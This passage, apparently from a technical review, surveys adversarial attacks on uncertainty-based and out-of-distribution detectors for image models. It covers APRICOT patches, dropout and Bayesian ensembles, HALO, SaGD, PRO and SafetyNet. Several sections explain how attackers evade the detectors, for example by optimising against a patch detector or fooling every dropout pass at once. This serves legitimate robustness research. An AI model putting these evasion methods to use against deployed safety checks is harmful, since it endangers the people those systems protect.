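The best evidence that uncertainty can expose physical patches comes from Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*. They designed 60 patches to make detectors report objects that weren't there, such as apples, cats or suitcases. Twenty volunteers photographed the printed patches in public places, producing 1,011 images, with the patch typically filling about 2% of each.

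When the researchers tested patches on the detector they were made for, the intended object appeared in only 17% of photographs for Faster R-CNN, 6% for SSD and 3% for RetinaNet. A false object of some kind appeared in 43%, 20% and 29% respectively. The detectors often labelled square patches as kites, and round ones as doughnuts or umbrellas.

Raw confidence was little use for spotting detections caused by patches, because their scores above the threshold of 0.3 had a similar distribution to those of other detections.

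Braunegg and colleagues then adapted two signals from Feinman and colleagues to a Faster R-CNN that had not been used to design the patches. They measured uncertainty by randomly switching off half the units in a late layer, and density by comparing a detection's internal features with those of ordinary detections with the same label. Patches caused 273 of the detector's 4,428 detections on the test photographs.

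Both signals effectively separated the patch detections from the other detections, and combining them worked only slightly better than using uncertainty alone. Braunegg and colleagues suggest that uncertainty worked because many patches were not detected as their intended class and instead fell near a boundary between classes. A patch detected as its intended class by a wide margin might not produce the same uncertainty.

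Some of the 4,155 remaining detections were ordinary mistakes or unusual objects, which could also have high uncertainty. Only four classes had at least ten patch detections, and the attackers hadn't tried to evade the check. The check examines only boxes that the detector reports, so it can't find a suppressed pedestrian, a limitation stated in the paper.

False alarms could also be a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a threshold caught 90% of the patch detections and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. It would raise about 246 correct alarms and 416 false ones, even though every photograph contained a patch. On ordinary streets, nearly all its alarms would be false.

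### Entropy in image segmentation

Segmentation models avoid the problem of the missing score. They assign a class to every pixel, so they still give probabilities for the area where they overlook a pedestrian. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, used this to look for attacks. They calculated the entropy of each pixel's class probabilities and averaged it over the N pixels in the image:

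E = (H_1 + … + H_N) / N

Their simplest detector compares this average with a threshold. A stronger one combines the average with two other measures of uncertainty and the average probability of each class, using logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Maag and Fischer trained it on clean images and images from one kind of attack, then tested it on other attacks.

One attack removed pedestrians from street scenes by giving their pixels the class of the nearest other object. The stronger detector distinguished these images from clean ones with up to 96.9% accuracy. Accuracy reached 100% for some other attacks and was above 80% on every model for attacks that targeted the least likely class. Each figure uses the best of 40 thresholds, and a designer would not know in advance which one that is.

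The detectors did worse against many-step untargeted attacks. These attacks made the model assign a few wrong classes to large areas of the image, often with high certainty, so the average entropy could fall below that of the clean image. A trigger that fires only on high entropy would miss such images. One that also fires on unusually low entropy could catch some of them, but an attacker who knew both limits could try to keep the average entropy between them.

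Maag and Fischer assume that the attacker may know everything about the segmentation model but nothing about the detector, which rules out adaptive attacks.

### Attacks that include the patch detector

Saha and colleagues showed how much can change when the attacker knows about a check. They trained a separate network to decide whether an image contained an adversarial patch, and it recognised 98.3% of their attacked images. They then added the patch detector to the attack, so that the search minimised

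L = L_hide + λ · L_detect

The first term falls as YOLO misses more of the chosen objects, the second falls as the patch detector's confidence that the image is clean rises, and λ sets their relative weight. The patch detector now recognised only 5.5% of the attacked images. Fooling it barely weakened the attack on YOLO, whose mAP rose only from 56.2% to 57.7%, compared with 76.9% on clean images.

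Blurring the image also raised mAP under attack, from 56.2% to 71.5%, but a patch trained with the blur in place brought it down to 53.3%. Saha and colleagues note that a defender could train a new patch detector on the new patches, and an attacker could then respond again. An attacker can also make patches less conspicuous without attacking the patch detector directly. Zhu and colleagues used smaller patches whose texture blended into the photograph. In one example, their patch detector gave a 24% probability of an attack, compared with 57% to 90% for six other methods.

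Zheng and colleagues tested methods that find and remove a patch before detection, using attacks designed around each method. Many failed, but one called PAD held up well. It uses a large segmentation model to look for regions that don't fit the scene. The researchers think this makes it hard for an attacker to obtain useful gradients, though a better attack might still do so. PAD also sometimes misidentified people as patches in the physical tests, and at about 30 seconds per image it is far too slow for a moving car.

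## Uncertainty from ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks

The dropout signal that separated APRICOT's patches from ordinary detections is one of several that compare predictions from more than one model. A single softmax score reflects only how far one network's top logit exceeds the others. It doesn't show whether another network, trained equally well on the same data, would classify the input differently.

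Engineers get the extra answers in three main ways. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout, which the landmine study used, randomly switches off units on each pass, so thirty passes behave like thirty slightly different networks. A Bayesian neural network, the kind Rawat and colleagues tested, samples its weights from a distribution called the posterior. Training produces the posterior by starting from a broad distribution and shifting it towards weights that fit the data.

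Nobody can calculate the posterior of a realistic network exactly. Researchers treat Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as the gold standard because its samples approach the true posterior if it runs for long enough. However, HMC is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution and works for much larger networks. Monte Carlo dropout can be seen as a crude form of variational inference.

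### Splitting the entropy

All three methods average the probabilities from T models or passes. The entropy of that average, the total uncertainty, splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (H(p_1) + … + H(p_T)) / T + I

Here p_1 to p_T are the lists of class probabilities from the individual models, and p̄ is their average. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is high when each model is unsure, and researchers usually read it as ambiguity in the data. The second, the mutual information I, is high when the models disagree. Researchers use it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, since disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

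The table gives a worked example of this, with two models that classify a mark as either a 1 or a 9. The mark is a 1, and the probabilities are invented.

| Case | Probability of 9, model A | Probability of 9, model B | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Models disagree | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.693 | 0.098 | 0.595 |
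| Both wrong | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.135 | 0.133 | 0.002 |

Total entropy is the same in the first two cases because the average is an even split in both. Mutual information differs, so it can distinguish a smudged digit from an input on which the models disagree. In the last case, the models agree and the average score for the 9 is 0.97, so every uncertainty measure is low and the invoice goes through.

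Mutual information can never exceed total entropy, because the expected entropy cannot be negative. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that anything that makes the averaged prediction confident also forces the mutual information down. If the average score for one of two classes is 0.99, the total entropy is 0.056, and the mutual information is at most that. An attacker who makes the average confident therefore doesn't have to reduce disagreement separately. Some detectors use the variance of the probabilities across passes, but Smith and Gal show that this is roughly proportional to mutual information, so it has the same weakness.

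Causing false alarms is easier, because an attacker has to fool only one of the two models to move them from agreement on the right answer to the middle row of the table.

### The case for using several models

The practical argument for combining models is that an over-confidence attack has to push many of them towards the same wrong answer, and a change that fools one model often fails on another. A more ambitious argument applies to Bayesian networks. Training data constrain a network's predictions near the data. Farther away, many sets of weights that fit the data equally well predict different things, so samples from the posterior should disagree. If attacked images lie away from natural ones, an ideal Bayesian network should be uncertain about them.

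*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) assumes that natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images. It proves that a network with no remaining error is then vulnerable only in directions that lead out of that part, and that for any such network there is another with the same error whose loss slopes the opposite way in those directions. For example, one sampled network's loss might rise by 3 per unit of change in some direction while another's falls by 3. These slopes cancel when averaged over the whole posterior, so the average has no gradient for an attacker to follow, even if every sampled network is easy to attack by itself.

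The proof requires infinitely wide networks, unlimited training data, and natural images that lie on a flat surface within the larger space. It also rules out only attacks that rely on the gradient, because a zero gradient at the starting image does not guarantee that every nearby image is safe.

Smith and Gal supported using mutual information with an experiment that blended pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. One blend passed through shapes that still looked like digits, and the other laid one image faintly over the other. Total entropy rose in the middle of both blends. Mutual information peaked only for the overlaid images, which did not resemble anything in the training data.

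They then trained a ResNet with dropout in its last layers to tell cats from dogs, and tried to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. Against two multi-step attacks, mutual information had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.73. Total entropy had an AUROC below 0.1, so an attacked photograph nearly always had lower entropy than a clean or noisy one. That would be strong evidence that attacked inputs look more certain than noisy ones.

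In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found errors in the experiment's code. It cropped the noisy images wrongly, let statistics from the test images leak into the predictions, and applied softmax twice. After they corrected these errors, neither total entropy nor mutual information detected attacked images better than chance. The very low score for entropy came from the same code, so it is unreliable too.

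Smith and Gal mapped a digit classifier's dropout uncertainty and found "holes" far from the training data where it was confident about meaningless images, including a squiggle that it labelled a 2. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes. They suggested that dropout covers only one group of plausible weights and misses others that fit the data just as well.

### Making wrong answers look safer than right ones

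Galil and El-Yaniv tested their attack on ensembles and dropout as well as on ordinary scores. The attack takes a single step that raises the model's confidence in a wrong answer or lowers it in a right one. If the step changes the model's label, the attacker halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. Because the attack leaves every label unchanged, a company that monitored only accuracy would not notice it.

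They measured the damage by the area under the risk-coverage curve, or average selective risk, multiplied by 1,000. In the black-box test on ResNet50, with changes of at most 0.005, the area rose from 69.9 to 436.9, so the average error rate among accepted images went from 7% to 44%. Accuracy remained at 76.01%. The ten stand-in models used to design the attack were also ResNet50s, which probably explains why the damage was so much worse than in the black-box test on EfficientNetB0.

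Ensembles resisted better, as the next table shows. Lower figures are better, and the black-box attack on the ensemble again used ResNet50 stand-ins.

| Model | No attack | Black-box, 0.005 | White-box, 0.0005 | White-box, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 69.9 | 436.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 |
| Five ResNet50s | 63.8 | 279.1 | 154.8 | 523.3 |
| Ten ResNet50s | 63.0 | not tested | 133.7 | 510.5 |

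When the attacker had full access and made tiny changes to the input, an ensemble of ten cut the damage by about half. When the changes were ten times larger, the ensemble made almost no difference. The attacker's knowledge of the architecture mattered more. When the attacker's stand-in models were networks of other types, the black-box attack on the ensemble of five raised the area only to 182.1. A disagreement trigger is therefore most useful against an attacker who has to guess what kind of models the company runs, though even then the average risk almost tripled.

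Dropout helped less. For MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, the black-box attack raised the area to 236.9 with the ordinary score and to 212.6 with entropy averaged over 30 dropout passes. Under the white-box attack, the two figures were almost identical, at 624.8 and 622.9. The most damaging white-box attack targeted the ordinary softmax score with dropout switched off, while an attack aimed at the dropout entropy itself reached only 587.6. Galil and El-Yaniv found the same when the trigger used variance across passes as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Keeping the choice of uncertainty measure secret would therefore not have protected the system.

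SelectiveNet is trained to reject its own mistakes, using a separate output that accepts or rejects each prediction. Attacks still raised its error rate on the CIFAR-10 images it accepted from 0.67% to 8.29%.

An attacker who lacks the true labels can use another accurate model's predictions instead. Some attackers don't care whether the predictions are correct. For example, someone who wants a lender to fail could raise the confidence of the lender's model whenever it recommends a loan and lower the confidence whenever it recommends a refusal.

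### Fooling every dropout pass at once

The attack above exploits mistakes that a model already makes. To create a new mistake and hide it from a dropout trigger, an attacker has to change the predicted label on almost every pass. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested how hard this is, using the dropout half of Feinman and colleagues' detector. Their version ran each image through the network 30 times and flagged it if the summed variance of the class probabilities exceeded 0.02.

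On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of images altered by two older attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of unaltered digits. It caught 75% of those altered by Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, which was not yet designed to evade the detector. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95%. An image just past a decision boundary may well change label when dropout switches off some units, which would explain why the detector catches so many of these images.

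Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade the detector by treating "adversarial" as an additional class to avoid. The detector still caught 60% of the images. A researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the defence was fairly strong. They traced the failure to their loss function, which gave the search poor gradients because it computed uncertainty from probabilities instead of logits.

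They then dropped the uncertainty term altogether. They drew K random dropout patterns, treated each as a separate fixed network, and minimised the sum

L = ℓ_1(x') + … + ℓ_K(x')

where ℓ_j measures how far network j is from giving the target class a clear lead. If enough of these networks agree on the wrong label, a fresh random pass will almost certainly agree too. The variance then falls and the alarm stays silent. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

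Dropout forced the attacker to make larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average Euclidean length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10, it grew about fivefold but remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences they studied that they had not completely broken.

Hiding the network's weights adds little to this protection. The attack already has to work for dropout patterns that the attacker hasn't seen, so it also tends to work on other networks. On MNIST, 90% of the altered digits fooled a second network trained on different data, and allowing 15% more distortion raised this to 98%.

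### Bayesian networks under stronger attacks

Dropout only roughly approximates a Bayesian network, so a better Bayesian network might succeed where dropout failed. Feng and colleagues tested four kinds of Bayesian network, including networks trained with HMC. They gave the attacker full access to the network and used two attacks. The first was ordinary PGD with 40 steps, aimed only at causing a wrong label. The second, PGD+, added another 40 steps that lowered the network's total uncertainty while keeping the change to the input within the same size limit. Unlike Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, PGD+ doesn't need true labels.

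For each test, they mixed equal numbers of clean and altered images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and calculated accuracy on the rest. They averaged this accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network classifies every clean image correctly and every altered one wrongly, the average is 87.5% with perfect detection, 50% with random rejection, and 12.5% when all the clean images are rejected first.

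The table shows the results for MNIST, in percent.

| Training method | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 100 | 87 | 63 | 60 |
| Dropout | 100 | 83 | 25 | 27 |
| Variational inference over weights | 100 | 75 | 35 | 20 |
| Variational inference over functions | 99 | 89 | 39 | 18 |

The networks could still classify the noisy digits, so the first column shows that the noise did little harm, not that the networks detected it. The FGSM scores fit Rawat and colleagues' earlier finding that a one-step attack raises uncertainty. Under PGD, three of the four methods did worse than random rejection. They assigned lower uncertainty to the attacked digits than to the genuine ones, even though PGD was not designed to lower uncertainty.

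HMC is a partial exception, because its scores of 63 and 60 mean that its uncertainty still carried some information about which digits had been attacked. But on FashionMNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, HMC scored 48 under PGD and 41 under PGD+. Feng and colleagues did not run it on CIFAR-10, where every other method scored about 20 under PGD+. The limit on the size of the change was also generous for MNIST, at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

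Uncertainty also failed to pick out unfamiliar images after an attacker had altered them. Feng and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of house numbers, for which a CIFAR-10 network has no correct label. Without an attack, rejecting the most uncertain images gave an average accuracy of 78% to 81%, depending on the method. When they altered the house numbers to lower the networks' uncertainty, average accuracy fell to about 15%, because the networks now rejected nearly all the CIFAR-10 photographs before the house numbers.

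These results contradict the experiments that accompanied Bortolussi and colleagues' proof. A network trained with HMC had appeared to classify 97% of MNIST digits correctly under PGD. Feng and colleagues found that its logits were so large that many gradients had rounded to zero, and that this code, too, applied softmax twice. Accuracy fell to 2% once they fixed these problems. They do not dispute the proof, which describes infinitely wide networks, but the networks in the experiments evidently did not behave like infinitely wide ones.

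*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* later made such attacks more general. Its method needs samples of a model's weights and the gradients of its predictions, but no exact formula for the posterior. In one test, a Bayesian digit classifier gave letters from A to J noticeably higher entropy than digits, as it should. Changes with a Euclidean length of 0.5 (about 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly over the 784 pixels) almost removed the difference.

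The paper also covers models that predict a number, using the example of a winery that reports slightly altered chemical measurements to a rating agency. The agency's Bayesian network had put the chance that the wine's quality exceeded 7.5 at almost zero, and the attack raised it above 90%. In a related test, an attacker who knew the training data but not the architecture shifted the wine's expected price nearly as well as one with full access. The attack was noticeably weaker when the attacker had only a third of the training data.

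### Whether adversarial training helps

Training on attacked images partly protects the uncertainty score as well as the label. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) examined 23 image classifiers that other researchers had trained this way. For each image, they searched for the changes that lowered and raised entropy the most within the usual size limit. The gap between the two resulting entropies measures how much an attacker can control the score.

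They also give a theoretical reason to expect a smaller gap. An under-confidence attack has to move an image towards a decision boundary, and adversarial training makes this harder. An over-confidence attack has further to go because adversarial training makes the model less confident to begin with. In their two-class analysis, if the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can shift the model's probability by β, the best trained model outputs

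α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z at 0.95 and β at 0.1, the model gives a more cautious probability of 0.86. A trigger set at 0.9 would now send that case to a clerk, so the company would have to choose a new threshold.

On CIFAR-10, the average gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on an entropy scale with a maximum of 2.30, excluding one model whose gradients may have hidden its weaknesses. On ImageNet, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 on a scale with a maximum of 6.91. Attackers therefore kept a good deal of control. It is hard to say how much the training reduced that control, because the ranking contains no ordinarily trained models.

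A more practical test mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of ten unfamiliar classes and used entropy to tell them apart. Six adversarially trained networks had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84 before the attack. After Ledda and colleagues altered the unfamiliar photographs to lower their entropy, five of the networks scored between 0.64 and 0.68. The sixth fell to 0.35, which means its entropy was usually lower for the unfamiliar photographs than for the familiar ones. Resistance to label changes therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable uncertainty score, so a designer has to test the score itself.

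Galil and El-Yaniv compared EfficientNetB0 with a version trained on adversarial images and saw no significant gain against their attack, but their results are more mixed. Adversarial training reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve from 291.5 to 144.7 (lower is better) for white-box changes of at most 0.0005. For changes of at most 0.005, it slightly increased the area, from 553.3 to 569.9.

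Ledda and colleagues tested only the entropy of single networks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* provides the best evidence here for Bayesian networks, which it trained on MNIST and attacked with 50 steps of PGD. An undefended network classified 6% of the attacked digits correctly. Training on one-step attacks raised this only to 14%, while training on a varied mixture of attacks raised it to 70% and kept accuracy on clean digits at 97%. The mixture included attacks like those in the test, which inflates the result. But a network trained against a second network that learned to generate attacks also reached 60%.

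Filtering by uncertainty also worked better with both of these networks. The researchers mixed digits with pictures of clothing and attacked both groups, making the digits look uncertain and the clothing look familiar. They discarded the more uncertain half of the images. At every attack strength, the two networks were more accurate on the remaining images than the other defences tested. No comparable result is available for larger photographs, where earlier defences that looked good on MNIST have often failed.

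## Detectors for unfamiliar or manipulated inputs

Ensembles and dropout measure how much several predictions differ. A designer can also add a separate detector that examines the input itself or the network's internal response to it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector tests whether an input resembles the training data. In the invoice system, it might stop a restaurant menu uploaded by mistake. A manipulation detector looks for signs of deliberate alteration. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) divides manipulation detectors into supervised detectors, which learn from examples of attacks, and unsupervised detectors, which learn only from normal data.

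### Two measures of familiarity

Many OOD detectors measure distance in feature space. A network's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and images of the same class tend to have similar features. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, scale each list to length 1 and use the score

S(x) = ‖h − h_(k)‖

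where h is the list for the new image and h_(k) is the list for its k-th nearest neighbour among the training images. If h is (1, 0) and the neighbour's list is (0.8, 0.6), the distance is 0.63. A large distance means that few training images have similar features. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the nearest prevents a single odd training image from making an odd input look familiar.

The energy score uses the logits:

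E(x) = −ln( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) )

The sum in brackets is the softmax denominator. Adding 100 to every logit lowers the energy by 100, so energy measures the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. Familiar images tend to produce at least one large logit, so they have low energy. The detector flags any input whose energy is too high.

The table adds energy scores to the earlier example of a mark that might be a 1, a 9 or a 4. The logits are again invented.

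| Image | Logits for 1, 9 and 4 | Softmax score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scan of a 1 | 6, 2, 1 | 0.98 | −6.02 |
| Noisy scan of a 1 | 3.2, 2.4, 1.5 | 0.61 | −3.69 |
| Unfamiliar mark | 0, −5, −6 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Finished attack | 2, 11, 1 | above 0.999 | −11.00 |
| Attack with limited logits | 2, 6, 1 | 0.98 | −6.02 |

An energy threshold of −3 rejects the unfamiliar mark, which a confidence trigger would accept, but fails to reject either attack. The finished attack looks the most familiar because the attacker raised the 9's logit to get a high score.

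### Familiar-looking errors and disguised strangers

A small alteration barely changes an image's pixels, so an attacked invoice still looks like an invoice. Its features may move much further, but an attack that aims for a 9 tends to move them towards those of genuine 9s. Carlini and Wagner measured this with a detector from Feinman and colleagues that scores the density of training images around a new one:

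D(x) = average over s in X_t of exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² )

X_t is the set of training images with the label the network gave x, and σ controls how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images had a higher density than their originals, even though the attack wasn't designed to raise it. A low-density alarm would usually have flagged the genuine image first.

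The restaurant menu presents the opposite problem. Nobody has tampered with it, so a manipulation detector has no traces to find. An attacker can try to get the menu past the OOD detector with small changes that lower its energy score or move its features closer to those of an invoice.

Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, define attacks in both directions. If g is the OOD score and τ is the threshold above which the detector rejects an input, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that

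g(x + δ) > τ, when x is familiar

g(x + δ) ≤ τ, when x is unfamiliar

The first attack causes needless alarms, as an under-confidence attack does, while the second prevents a needed alarm. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should slow down when fog makes the road look unfamiliar. An attacker who can alter the camera's images could make the foggy road look ordinary.

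### Training against both attacks

Outlier exposure is a common way to build an OOD detector. Engineers collect a second set of images that belong to none of the classes, and train the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for those images. High entropy then signals an unfamiliar input. Adversarial training makes a network's output harder to change, but it may not protect this signal.

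Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested that idea on points in a plane. Two squares in the middle contained the familiar classes and two squares in the corners contained unfamiliar data, far enough apart for a perfect solution to exist. A network trained with outlier exposure alone separated the unaltered points but failed under attack. Adding attacks on the familiar points during training protected those points, but some unfamiliar points could still evade detection. Attacking only the unfamiliar points during training had the opposite effect. Only a network trained on both kinds of attack resisted both.

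HALO applies this to images. It minimises the sum of two losses, with a weight on the second:

L_familiar = CE(x, y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

L_unfamiliar = KL( f(x) ‖ uniform ) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

CE is the usual loss for the correct label y, f(x) is the list of class probabilities, and KL measures how far apart two such lists are. The maximum is over all changes δ within the size limit. The first term in each line makes the network confident about familiar images and unsure about unfamiliar ones. The second penalises the network for any change in its output that an attack can cause. Another term, which uses labels from an ordinary network, limits the drop in accuracy on clean images.

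The main tests used CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar images. The table shows how well models trained in four different ways separated these photographs from pictures of house numbers, measured by AUROC, under a 40-step attack of size 8/255 on the OOD score.

| Training | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, no attacks | 0.997 | 0.042 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
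| Attacks on unfamiliar images only (ATOM) | 0.989 | 0.257 | 0.513 | 0.000 |
| Attacks on familiar images only (TRADES) | 0.801 | 0.647 | 0.673 | 0.518 |
| Attacks on both (HALO) | 0.946 | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.619 |

Plain outlier exposure gave almost perfect results when there was no attack. An AUROC of zero means that practically every altered house number scored as more familiar than every photograph. The third row shows a standard method for making classifiers robust. It helped with OOD detection to some extent, more than the points in the plane would suggest, but it weakened detection on clean images and was little better than chance when the attacker altered both groups.

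A supplier can alter only what he sends, so the two middle columns probably match his situation better than the last one does. Even in those columns, HALO leaves a substantial overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. It also performed poorly when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. Against CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs in other classes, its AUROC was 0.834 without an attack and 0.489 with both groups attacked. When CIFAR-100 provided the familiar images instead, no method's AUROC exceeded 0.5 with both groups attacked.

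The choice of OOD score mattered much less than the training. When both familiar and unfamiliar images were under attack, a HALO network had an average AUROC of 0.627 with the energy score, 0.618 with the ordinary softmax score and 0.596 with a distance-based score across six sets of unfamiliar images.

### A geometric defence

Li and colleagues protect a distance score without a second set of images. Their method, SaGD, arranges the features in two curved spaces. One is the surface of a sphere, where training pulls each class into a tight cluster and pushes the clusters apart. The other is a hyperbolic space, which suits hierarchical data, such as breeds within species. SaGD trains on attacked images and favours network weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

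Each detector's threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, an undefended nearest-neighbour detector also accepted 18% of unfamiliar images without an attack and 78% under PGD. SaGD accepted 22% without an attack and 29% under PGD. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, SaGD accepted about half of the unfamiliar images, averaged over the no-attack condition and five attacks.

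Most of the protection came from training on attacked images. Leaving them out raised the CIFAR-10 average from 28% to 73%, while leaving out the search for stable weights raised it only to 32%. The type of training attack also mattered greatly. SaGD uses Jitter, which adds random noise to the attacker's loss, and replacing it with PGD raised the average to 79%.

These results probably overstate SaGD's resistance to a determined attacker, because the tested attacks were designed to change the classifier's label. An attacker who knew about SaGD would try to reduce the distance S(x) directly, and Li and colleagues describe no attack of that kind. They do report "adaptive" attacks, by which they mean a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. On CIFAR-100, SaGD detected unfamiliar images slightly better under four of the five main attacks than it did without an attack, which suggests that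 those four hardly affected the distance score.

SaGD also has a different goal from a fail-safe trigger. Li and colleagues criticise earlier detectors for rejecting attacked images of familiar classes, which causes many alarms, and they want SaGD to accept such images. Accepting them is reasonable if the classifier still labels them correctly, but if the attack makes it read a 1 as a 9, a detector that meets this goal will let the wrong amount through.

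### Scoring an input by its stability

Another recent method attacks every input on purpose. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that small changes reduce a network's confidence more easily on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Their method, PRO, replaces a confidence score g with the lowest value it can find nearby:

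g*(x) = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g(x + δ)

The detector takes a few steps in the direction that lowers the confidence score, records the score after each step, and keeps the minimum. Suppose a familiar image and an unfamiliar one both start at 0.95. If the search lowers the first to 0.92 and the second to 0.60, a threshold of 0.9 separates them.

On CIFAR-10, with a network hardened against common corruptions, the search reduced the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted from 33% to 26% for the ordinary softmax score and from 43% to 20% for a score similar to entropy. The thresholds again accepted 95% of familiar images. The benefit was small on ImageNet and nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100, where the share for similar-looking unfamiliar images fell only from 53.0% to 52.4%. Chen and colleagues found that the scores of familiar images become less stable as the number of classes grows,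 which would explain the smaller benefit.

The main tests of PRO use natural unfamiliar images, not attacked ones. PRO should lower the score of an attacked image just past a decision boundary, since a small change can undo the attack. An image well inside the region of the wrong class might keep its high score. An attacker who knows about PRO would look for an image that the model still misclassifies with high confidence after any small change. Finding one is harder, but attackers already solve a similar problem when they make one image fool many dropout networks.

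### Ten detectors in 2017

Researchers had high hopes for manipulation detectors in 2016 and 2017, because many had failed to make networks classify attacked images correctly and detecting the attack seemed easier. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker didn't know that a detector existed, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew its type but had to develop attacks using a similar detector trained on other data.

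Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the first attacker, mainly because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. One detector, a small network that reads the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of images from two simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's own attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of genuine images.

Two other detectors were trained to recognise attacked images, one with an extra class and the other with a second network. On handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of attacks by someone who didn't know about them. Carlini and Wagner then treated "adversarial" as an extra class to avoid. This method had worked poorly against dropout, but it beat these two detectors every time, with changes to the image only about 10% larger than in the earlier attacks. Attacks developed on a copy of the detectors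 worked 98% of the time.

Some detectors relied on quirks of a particular dataset. One used principal component analysis, which re-expresses an image as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the data. Attacked images of digits contained unusually large amounts of the patterns that vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around each digit, where pixels are nearly always zero in genuine images but not in attacked ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, and even on digits, an attacker could avoid detection by not changing those patterns.

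Another approach tested statistically whether a whole batch of images came from the same source as the genuine ones. It failed to distinguish 100 attacked digits from genuine digits, and failed on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images. Blurring each image before classifying it undid 80% of attacks that moved the image just past the decision boundary. But a blur is equivalent to another layer of the network, and an attack computed through that layer needed no larger changes to the image than before.

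The density detector was harder to evade on digits than on photographs. Carlini and Wagner first altered a digit with a standard attack, then continued the search with a penalty for low density until the digit's density was higher than that of half the training images. This raised the average length of the change from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. An attacker who knew the defence could evade all ten detectors, although evading the one based on dropout also required much larger changes, on both digits and photographs.

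### Squeezing the attacker between two alarms

In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) combined a confidence check with a detector for abnormal internal activity to try to catch attacks that either would miss alone. They found that attacked images that the network misclassified with high confidence produced more abnormal patterns of activity in its late layers. Images misclassified with low confidence were harder to detect this way, but the confidence check could reject them.

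SafetyNet reduces the output of each late unit to one of a few levels, which gives every image a short code. A second classifier compares this code c with stored codes c_i from genuine and attacked images:

F(c) = Σ α_i y_i exp( −‖c − c_i‖² / 2σ² ) + b

Here y_i marks whether stored code i came from a genuine or an attacked image, and training sets the weights α_i and the constant b. When σ is small, only stored codes very similar to c have any effect. The confidence check then rejects an image if its second highest probability is more than a quarter of its highest.

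Lu and colleagues attacked the classifier and the code detector together. On CIFAR-10, one attack produced images that fooled both 18.7% of the time. The classifier's confidence in those attacks averaged 69%, compared with 95% on unaltered images. Adding the confidence check reduced the success rate to 7.3% but also rejected 7% of unaltered images. On ImageNet, the check reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack from 26.4% to 15.1% and rejected 11% of unaltered images.

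How well a detector and a confidence check work together depends on the detector. When Lu and colleagues replaced the code detector with the network that reads internal layers, attacked images fooled it with an average confidence of 97%, and adding the confidence check lowered the attacks' success rate only from 12.3% to 11.6%.

The squeeze may not hold against a better attack. SafetyNet's steps and narrow comparisons give an attacker almost no gradient to follow, so Lu and colleagues attacked it using a smoothed imitation of the detector. Poor gradients had also made the dropout detector look strong until Carlini and Wagner changed their loss function. The attacks on SafetyNet also apparently didn't try to pass the confidence check, which requires the top logit to lead the second by only 1.4. An attacker could optimize for that lead and no more, then use the rest of the search to make the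 code look normal.

Adaptive attacks also defeated many later detectors. For example, Hosseini and colleagues evaded a detector based on added noise by copying the logits of genuine images. New detectors kept appearing with impressive results, and each took considerable work to test properly.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

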